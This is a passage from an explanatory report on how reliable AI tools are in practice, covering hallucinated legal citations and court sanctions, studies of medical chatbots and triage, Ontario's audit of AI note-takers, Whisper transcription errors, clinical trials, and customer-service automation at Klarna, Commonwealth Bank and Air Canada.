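AI products built for legal research were supposed to solve this problem. Most use **retrieval-augmented generation**, in which a program searches a collection of real documents and gives the model the results along with the user's question. Some vendors advertised that this avoided or eliminated hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, with about 200 legal questions. According to UNC Law Library, the version of the study published in 2025 reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for these tools, lower than the rate for GPT-4 on its own.

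The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a real source that didn't support it. A tool could therefore fail their test even if every link led to a real case, as promised. Retrieval handles that part of the problem well, but a lawyer who heard "hallucination-free" would reasonably have expected more than links to real cases.

The rates are for products from 2024 and are weak evidence about those on sale now. Invented references, at least, have become much rarer. The Russian-language report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский [Gubailovsky]) describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over time and found that the newest models hardly ever cite publications that don't exist. The study covered published works, not court decisions, but Charlotin's quarterly figures have also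 been falling.

A 2026 test found problems that are harder to see than invented citations and can occur even when every case cited is real. The legal AI company Harvey had models write briefs using real court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that another court had set aside.

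The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how such errors reach a court. Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, was representing a man appealing his sentence after pleading guilty to drug charges. A member of Howe's staff uploaded the documents to Westlaw's AI program, CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and Howe spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that didn't appear in the cited sources. The brief also said that an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence of the kind at issue, when it had upheld one.

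Howe said that he had never used CoCounsel for an appeal brief and wasn't familiar with it. The judges replied that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They did not find out whether Westlaw's name had made him less careful. That would be understandable, since lawyers have long relied on Westlaw for the text of real cases, but the reliability of its case library doesn't show that an AI draft is reliable.

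### Sanctions and the duty to verify

American courts have mostly applied an existing duty. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing vouches for its legal arguments after a reasonable inquiry. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use, and that citing real cases did not excuse Howe. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client got a new lawyer but had to wait longer.

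The law firm Kegler Brown observes that courts agree on the duty but differ on the punishment. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over a dissent that called for sanctions. Of the 587 entries on American lawyers that Vaquill examined, only 116 recorded a professional sanction. The largest sum was about $110,000, and the median among entries with a sum was $3,000.

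Penalties often depend on how the lawyer responds after someone notices an invented citation. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a smaller penalty if she had been more forthcoming. This encourages lawyers to admit mistakes, which saves time. It does less to encourage them to check citations before filing, because a lawyer who expects leniency for a quick apology has less reason to worry about citing a case unread.

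Some states have written the duty into new rules. New York's Part 161 requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their submissions (NY Daily Record, 2026). The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026), No. SC2026-0673, provides that since June 15 everyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

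Florida's local courts had been requiring people to disclose their use of AI, and a companion order now forbids such requirements. That seems sensible, because a disclosure shows which tool someone used but not whether the citations are right, and people may not know that a search page or word processor used AI. The new rule is also strict about whether cited cases exist. Signers vouch for the merits only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but they vouch for the existence of the cases without that qualification. Under this wording, Schwartz's sincere belief in ChatGPT would not have been a defence.

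### Why publicity did not stop it

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the *Mata* story would spread widely enough to keep lawyers from repeating the mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. One reason it was wrong is that AI use is growing. In a Law360 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year before. With more users, the number of bad filings could rise even if each user became more careful.

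The publicity was also mostly about lawyers, but most of those caught in the United States represent themselves. They may never have heard of *Mata*, and they have no licence to lose. Lawyers who had heard of it learned to look for invented cases, which doesn't help much with false quotations from real ones. *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (LawSites, 2026) describes briefs that repeatedly attributed a sentence about frivolous lawsuits to a decision about lawyers' hourly rates. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law.

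Automation complacency may also contribute, since a lawyer whose last 20 AI citations were real has less reason to expect the next to be false. How common this is can't be determined from the court records, because they describe only the filing that went wrong.

### Whether checking every citation is workable

For a citation, the rule "nobody files it until a person has checked it" is a small deployment gate. How much work it takes depends on the kind of error. Hicks, who writes for the nonprofit Free Law Project, sorts the errors roughly like this:

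| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free lookup in a database |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| Another court has overturned the case | A citator, usually a paid service that tracks later decisions |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Checking whether a cited case exists is easy. Free Law Project's software compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. There is little excuse for skipping this check, but its value falls as models improve. Suppose that 100 AI-written briefs contain 10 invented cases and 50 false quotations or misstated rulings. A perfect lookup catches a sixth of the errors. If 100 briefs from a newer model contain only 1 invented case and 30 errors of the other kinds, the same lookup catches 1 in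 31. The newer briefs have fewer errors, but a clean lookup result is a less useful guide to whether any remain.

Reading every case takes much longer, but a lawyer who writes a brief without AI has to read the cited passages too. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes ten minutes to read at the relevant page, the reading takes five hours. PointOne's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Docs Surge*, from another legal software vendor, argues that verifying each citation by hand cancels out the time that AI saves. That would be true for someone who had hoped to file the draft immediately, but a fair comparison covers the whole job, including the time AI can still save on finding cases and writing the first draft.

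In *Farris*, Howe seems to have had enough time to check his citations. He spent six hours on the draft of the main brief, and searching three sources for three quotations would have taken a few minutes. But he worked on the text without checking the sources it cited. Checking the citations first and editing the style last would have helped more than extra hours.

A firm that checks citations before filing also needs a rule for what happens when a check fails. Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and explained the failure away. The firm could leave out any case that nobody can open, whatever the reason. It also matters where the lawyer looks. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order, and UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Both services removed it within days. Asking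 the chatbot is worse than searching either database, because the program that invented a case can also wrongly confirm that it is real.

Checking citations is hardest for people without a lawyer. They can use the free lookup, but the later checks require a paid service or legal training. Florida's requirement is worded the same for them as for law firms. For them, a workable safeguard probably has to be built into the tool, which could block any citation it can't open and link to.

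Court records are a poor guide to AI's benefits because courts see few of the filings in which it helped. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested for benefits in a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Law students did six legal tasks with a reasoning model from OpenAI, with a retrieval-based legal tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on most tasks, in some cases more than doubling it. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis but introduced some hallucinations. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI.

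## Medicine: from exam scores to patients and their records

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering program, Watson, beat two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television. IBM soon offered the technology to doctors. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that Watson would support its campaign to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained a separate product, Watson for Oncology, to recommend treatments, and IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries.

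Watson could win a quiz show despite getting some clues wrong, and it buzzed only when its estimated confidence in an answer was high enough. An oncologist can't skip the difficult patients. Many treatment decisions also have no agreed answer, so researchers often tested Watson for Oncology by counting how often it agreed with doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But agreement doesn't show that patients do better, and a program that repeats what the doctors have already decided adds little.

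Hospitals bought IBM's Watson for Oncology before anyone had shown that it improved treatment. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from the program. Its trainers had relied on a small number of hypothetical patients. MD Anderson had already shelved its own Watson project, which University of Texas auditors said had cost about $62 million. The auditors examined the contracts, not whether the system worked. IBM eventually dropped Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health-data business.

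### From exam questions to patients' questions

Language models earned their reputation in medicine through licensing exams. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on the US medical licensing exam. Exam questions are written by people who know which facts matter. They include the patient's age, relevant history and key symptom, and usually offer a few answers to choose from. But a patient may leave out the key symptom because she doesn't know it matters, or ask only whether stress could be causing her headache. Medical schools test separately whether students can draw out such facts, often using actors as patients. People who judge a chatbot as they would a doctor may assume it has this skill too.

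Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether people who use LLMs benefit from the models' medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario could suggest. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

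| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models advising a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

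In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Users left necessary information out of their opening message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and they added more later in only 7 of those 16. Users also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

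Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their results varied much less. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted people's choices of care and did not predict the conditions people named.

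The participants were acting out an illness, and the study ran in the autumn of 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence of how current chatbots perform. A newer model may ask better questions, but only a test with real users could show this, because exam scores don't measure it.

### How often chatbots miss an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. (**Triage** is deciding how urgently a patient needs care.) They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms.

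The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. The chatbot under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, usually by advising the person to see a doctor within a day or two. It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it missed none in 128 responses. Across all six conditions, the rate was 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the result depends heavily on which emergencies are tested.

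Some of the failures would be hard for a user to anticipate. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the patient's message.

The answer format also affects the measured failure rate. Ramaswamy's group made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions. With a more natural message, they under-triaged 50% of the time when they answered in free text and 21% when they had to choose a letter.

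In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which counted as an error because the right answer was the emergency department. Many of the free-text answers included advice to go straight there if some further sign was present, which a single letter can't express. The effect was reversed in a separate experiment on an asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 forced choices. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that it is safe. Their results are a good reason to distrust any single percentage for chatbot triage, alarming or reassuring.

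The most recent models look better but still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (July 2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, twice each. Lung specialists graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Model | Acceptable answers | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions | Consistent advice both times |
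|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 4.7% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 9.3% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 13.3% | 22% | 84.7% |

All three models did worst on the high-risk questions, where a mistake matters most. There were 50 of these questions, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is four answers, and its true rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

A chatbot could avoid underestimating urgency by sending everyone to hospital. In one condition of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 missed none of 28 psychiatric emergencies, but they assigned the right urgency level to fewer than half of all cases, mostly because they overestimated it. Needless visits cost money and fill waiting rooms, so an evaluation should count overestimates as well as missed emergencies.

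People also make triage errors. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same rating as a physician to 53% of children in an emergency department. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians on 76%, and Grok 3 on 47%. If the physicians were right, a hospital could have gained from using ChatGPT 4o and lost from using Grok 3, and it couldn't have predicted this difference from the general reputation of AI.

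### Ontario's approved note-takers

Doctors in Ontario can choose an AI note-taker from an official list of 20 products. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up the list after a competition, in consultation with health agencies. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the agency chose the products.

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their products and sent back the notes, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. They found errors in the notes from every product that the agency later approved.

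| Error | Approved products |
|---|---|
| Any of the errors below | 20 of 20 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one note | 17 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Fabricated content | 9 of 20 |
| Missed mental-health details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

The fabrications included blood tests and a referral to therapy that nobody in the recording had mentioned. One kind of invented statement was that the doctor had found "no masses" when no examination had taken place, which could lead the next doctor to skip the examination. If the 6 products in the last row are among the 17, 23 of the 40 notes left out something important about the patient's mental health.

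These results had little effect on the outcome because of how the agency scored the bids. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth up to 159, or 30%. The agency required 371 points overall but set no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor could score zero on accuracy, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass, while one with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 points for accuracy, so it would have passed without them.

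The agency approved the products even though its own evaluators had documented the failures. This differs from the usual case, in which an impressive demonstration hides a system's failures. The agency's test did not serve as a deployment gate, because no result could keep a product off the list.

Two perfect notes wouldn't have proved much either, since by the rule for flawless runs they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 78%. By the same reasoning, a product that gets two representative consultations wrong is unlikely to have an error rate below 22%, because at that rate it would fail both only 5% of the time. Two notes are therefore enough to raise serious doubts about a bad product, but far too few to show that a good one is reliable. Both limits assume that the recordings resemble ordinary visits, and two recordings can't represent the range of accents, ages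 and illnesses in a province.

The vendors also made their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and sending the best result. The auditor found no evidence that any vendor did this. If any did, their products are worse than the results suggest. Spence recommended mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to consider them. Live demonstrations would prevent reruns, but buyers would learn much more from a larger and more varied set of consultations.

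Approval then served as a demonstration for doctors who had not seen the test results. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, Ontario family doctors who use note-takers, recall in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that physicians were assured that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. They consider the agency's reliance on vendors' own statements a bigger problem than the hallucinations. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security report or certificate. According to Raza and Spithoff, journalists later found that one approved vendor had advertised with testimonials from nonexistent doctors.

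### Replies to the audit

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It argued that the weights were appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements in an earlier stage of the competition. That stage required comprehensive notes, but vendors met the requirement by declaring that their products complied. The agency agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, which matters more than changing the weights. With a pass mark of 70%, a vendor can score zero on any one criterion worth less than 30% and still win approval, so raising the weight for accuracy from 4% to 15%, for example, would not by itself have kept out a product that scored zero for accuracy.

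Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, stressed that the hallucinations had occurred in testing. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes him as saying that this was "not actually in operational use with doctors". But such tests are meant to predict how a product will behave in use, and doctors could then buy the products that had failed.

A better reply is that the products have changed. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk points out that the tests involved tools from 2024 and that the auditor did not examine how doctors use the current ones. Current products may well be much better, and the old failures are weak evidence about them, but their reliability is unknown until someone tests them. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one such test, reported in an August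 2026 preprint, in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial note-takers. In one mock consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

Falk also says that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review", and OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors adopt digital tools, had told them in its guidelines to check each note. A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit has a good chance of noticing the wrong drug, but a missing remark about the patient's low mood is harder to spot. Ontario did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had read a note. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore adding this step, but a click can't show how carefully a doctor read the note. Nobody has published the share of errors that Ontario's doctors catch.

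More than 5,000 physicians were in the province's programme, and Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* notes that no harm to patients had been reported. This is somewhat reassuring, because frequent and serious injuries would probably have come to light. But it is much weaker evidence about the harm most likely to follow from an incomplete record. If a note omits a patient's depression and it goes untreated, the next doctor has no reason to suspect the software.

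The audit also lacks a comparison with notes that doctors write themselves. In an American survey by Bell and colleagues (2020), about a fifth of patients who had read their doctor's notes reported a mistake, and around two-fifths of those patients considered it serious. These were patients' judgements, and the survey can't be compared directly with Ontario's test. But it does show that patients who refuse an AI note-taker may still get an inaccurate record. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (December 2026), Pettigrew and Longhurst urged patients to refuse, citing significant risks. Patients would need the error rates of both kinds of note to judge this advice.

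### Invented speech in Whisper transcripts

An AI note-taker has to transcribe a visit before it can summarise it, and transcription can introduce errors too. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that anyone can build into a product. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran it on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Nearly 40% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for instance because they added violence. They were more common in recordings with longer pauses.

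Even a 1% rate of inventions can affect many consultations, because each contains many short stretches of speech. If a consultation had 60 of them, and each had an independent 1% chance of an invention, 45% of consultations would contain at least one invention. The share in real clinics will be higher or lower because their recordings and software differ.

OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were nevertheless using a Whisper-based note-taker from the company Nabla. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, said it was working on the hallucinations, and estimated that its product had handled 7 million visits. It also deleted the original audio, citing data safety. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy, but it means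 that doctors can check a note only against their memory and auditors have no record of the visit to compare it with.

### Time saved and burnout

The main argument for AI note-takers is that they lighten doctors' workload. A geriatrician in Toronto told the medical publisher JMIR that his gets him home 30 minutes earlier. Randomised trials suggest that such savings are possible but vary by product. In one at the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians to Nabla's note-taker, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working for two months. Physicians with Nabla's product cut their time on notes by about 10% relative to the comparison group. The difference for Microsoft's product was too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the saving per AI-written note may have been larger.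 Burnout scores improved modestly with both products.

Majid Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial of a product from the company Abridge with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. Burnout scores fell, and clinicians spent about half an hour less per day on documentation. These benefits matter because exhausted doctors also make mistakes and leave the profession.

Physicians in the Los Angeles trial reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild harm to a patient. That is reassuring given the trial's size and length. It also suggests that harm is more likely to be found when researchers look for it, so the absence of reports in Ontario may not mean that no patients were harmed there. Neither trial was designed to measure the accuracy of the records, so a clinic that buys a note-taker because of these trials has good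 evidence about how it affects doctors' evening work, but much less about whether its notes are accurate.

Canada has expanded its use of AI note-takers. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) summarises a meeting at which Krista Balenko of Canada Health Infoway, a national digital-health organisation, described a programme offering free one-year licences to up to 10,000 clinicians. More than 10,000 signed up within two weeks, and clinicians have since used the tools in over 11.5 million patient visits. In an independent evaluation, about 80% of clinicians reported a significant reduction in mental load and three-quarters reported saving time. These results are the impressions of clinicians who had volunteered to use the tools. Infoway's selection process did include live demonstrations and testing of the vendors' products.

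Vendors are already adding functions for billing, completing forms and advising on care, and according to Balenko, clinicians increasingly see the note-taker as a first step toward using such tools. This is the same kind of scope expansion as in the imaginary clinic, and years of good notes would be poor evidence that the advice is reliable. Participants at the meeting generally thought that under-investing in health AI was riskier than adopting it more widely, as long as safeguards keep pace. One mentioned a physician who had declined to see a patient because the patient didn't want an AI note-taker in the room.

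### Trials that measured benefits to patients

Some medical AI has passed a much harder test. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Results published in 2025 showed that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with about the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. A follow-up in 2026 found no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings. Radiologists did less checking, but the researchers had tested that reduction on the screening task itself, with the patients it was meant for.

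Evidence on language models in clinics is more mixed, and the best of it comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult program, which ran on GPT-4o in the studies, reads a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious concern the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. In a Michigan Public (2026) account, a clinical officer named Njeri credits the program with helping her catch an infant's heart defect and says the child would otherwise have gone home.

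One such rescue shows that the program can help, and Penda went on to measure how often it did. Before the main study, its staff checked 100 random cases from an earlier version and found no harmful advice, which puts the upper limit for the rate of harmful advice at about 3%. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the program. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. Patients in the AI group were not significantly more likely to say that they felt better. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes.

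A team that included three of that study's Penda authors, but nobody from OpenAI, then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Since about 98% of patients did well in both groups, even a worthwhile benefit would have been hard to detect in 9,347 patients.

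The records again improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes in the AI group. They saw no sign that the program had caused serious harm. They also examined 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts, and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of these 1,000 cases and partly followed it in 573. The reviewers considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. The main problem was probably that clinicians ignored too much of the advice, since most of it was good. Korom and colleagues had found that the program's effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, and the clinicians in the trial may have been able to benefit more from it than they did.

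## Customer service: automated agents that answer, promise and refund

At Penda's clinics, a clinician decided what to do with each piece of AI advice. Customer-service chatbots usually answer the customer directly, and some can also change a booking or send money. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), members of the agent reliability group call the first arrangement augmentation and the second automation. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but may be unacceptable when nobody sees its output before it takes effect.

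Companies still have good reasons to automate customer service early. Thousands of people ask where their parcel is, managers can easily count the wages saved, and a wrong answer usually wastes a few minutes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a chat costs a shop $4 with a person and $0.50 with a bot, and that the bot gets 3 more chats wrong out of every 100. Automation pays as long as

$$\text{saving per chat} > \text{extra error rate} \times \text{average cost of an error}$$

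The shop saves $3.50 per chat, so it saves money overall unless the average error costs more than about $117. A wrong delivery date costs much less than that, but a wrong statement about a refund or employment law can cost much more. The customer or a third party may also bear the cost, in which case the shop's calculation leaves it out.

### What Klarna counted

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a support assistant built with OpenAI's technology in early 2024. In February it announced the results of the first month, which OpenAI also published:

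| Published figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of support chats | Count |
| Under 2 minutes to resolve a request, down from 11 | Measured time |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | Count |
| Customer satisfaction on par with human agents | Customers' ratings |
| The work of 700 full-time agents | Volume converted into jobs |
| $40 million more profit in 2024 | Forecast |

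None of these figures is an error rate. Klarna credited the fall in repeat inquiries to greater accuracy. That may be right, but customers also stop writing when they give up or believe a wrong answer. The bot may also have handled easier requests, which people would have settled in less than 11 minutes.

The figure of 700 agents depends heavily on assumptions. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had taken 11 minutes of one person's undivided attention, the work would have required about 2,600 full-time agents. Klarna may have reached the lower figure by assuming that agents handle several chats at once, or that some conversations would never have reached a person.

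The announcement impressed other companies. In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Sequoia Capital recalls that every company it talked to wanted to know, "How do we get the Klarna customer support thing?" Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's apparent success had changed how Klarna hired. Executives elsewhere had learned how many chats the bot handled and how fast, but not how often a similar bot would mislead their own customers.

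In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (*Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, The Star, 2025). He wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a human. He didn't say how much quality had fallen, and Klarna had been outsourcing more of its work as well as automating it, so his remark doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused.

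The return to human staff was also smaller than headlines suggested. Klarna had never stopped using people for support, and outsourcing firms still supplied it with a few thousand agents. The new scheme, which would eventually replace those agents with people logging in from home, had started with two workers. Siemiatkowski still expected the company's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". The journalist Floyd March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski had clarified his comments within two weeks.

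By November 2025, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025), Siemiatkowski was saying that the assistant did the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. In February 2026 Klarna reported that its headcount had dropped 49% since late 2022, and credited AI. That drop is a poor measure of how many support jobs the assistant replaced, because many of the people answering customers worked for contractors.

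Klarna's press release *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (November 17, 2026) introduces an AI assistant that shops, returns goods and books tables or babysitters for customers. It grew out of the company's shopping assistant, not its support bot, and only a small group of early users has it so far. Starting small is sensible because a wrong purchase does more harm than a wrong answer. But the trial can determine whether the assistant is ready for wider release only if Klarna has decided in advance how many wrong purchases are too many.

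### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia was much quicker to reverse its decision to cut jobs. In 2025 it introduced a voice bot to sort incoming calls, and in late July it announced it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, whose members answered the phones, disputed this and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

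After a three-week review, the bank kept the roles. It told Information Age that the decision to cut them had been incorrect. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* quotes the bank as admitting that its first assessment had overlooked relevant considerations. The bank also apologised to the staff, who could stay, move to another job or leave.

People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* attributes the claim that calls were rising to the union, and the bank's admission concerns its staffing decision. Some reports nonetheless present the case as proof that the bot failed to reduce calls. Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week gave weak support for the cuts, since it amounts to about nine calls a day for each of the 45 people. If an agent takes 30 calls a day, the bot had saved the work of about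 13 people.

### Answers that customers take as promises

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused him the discount, so he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

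In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

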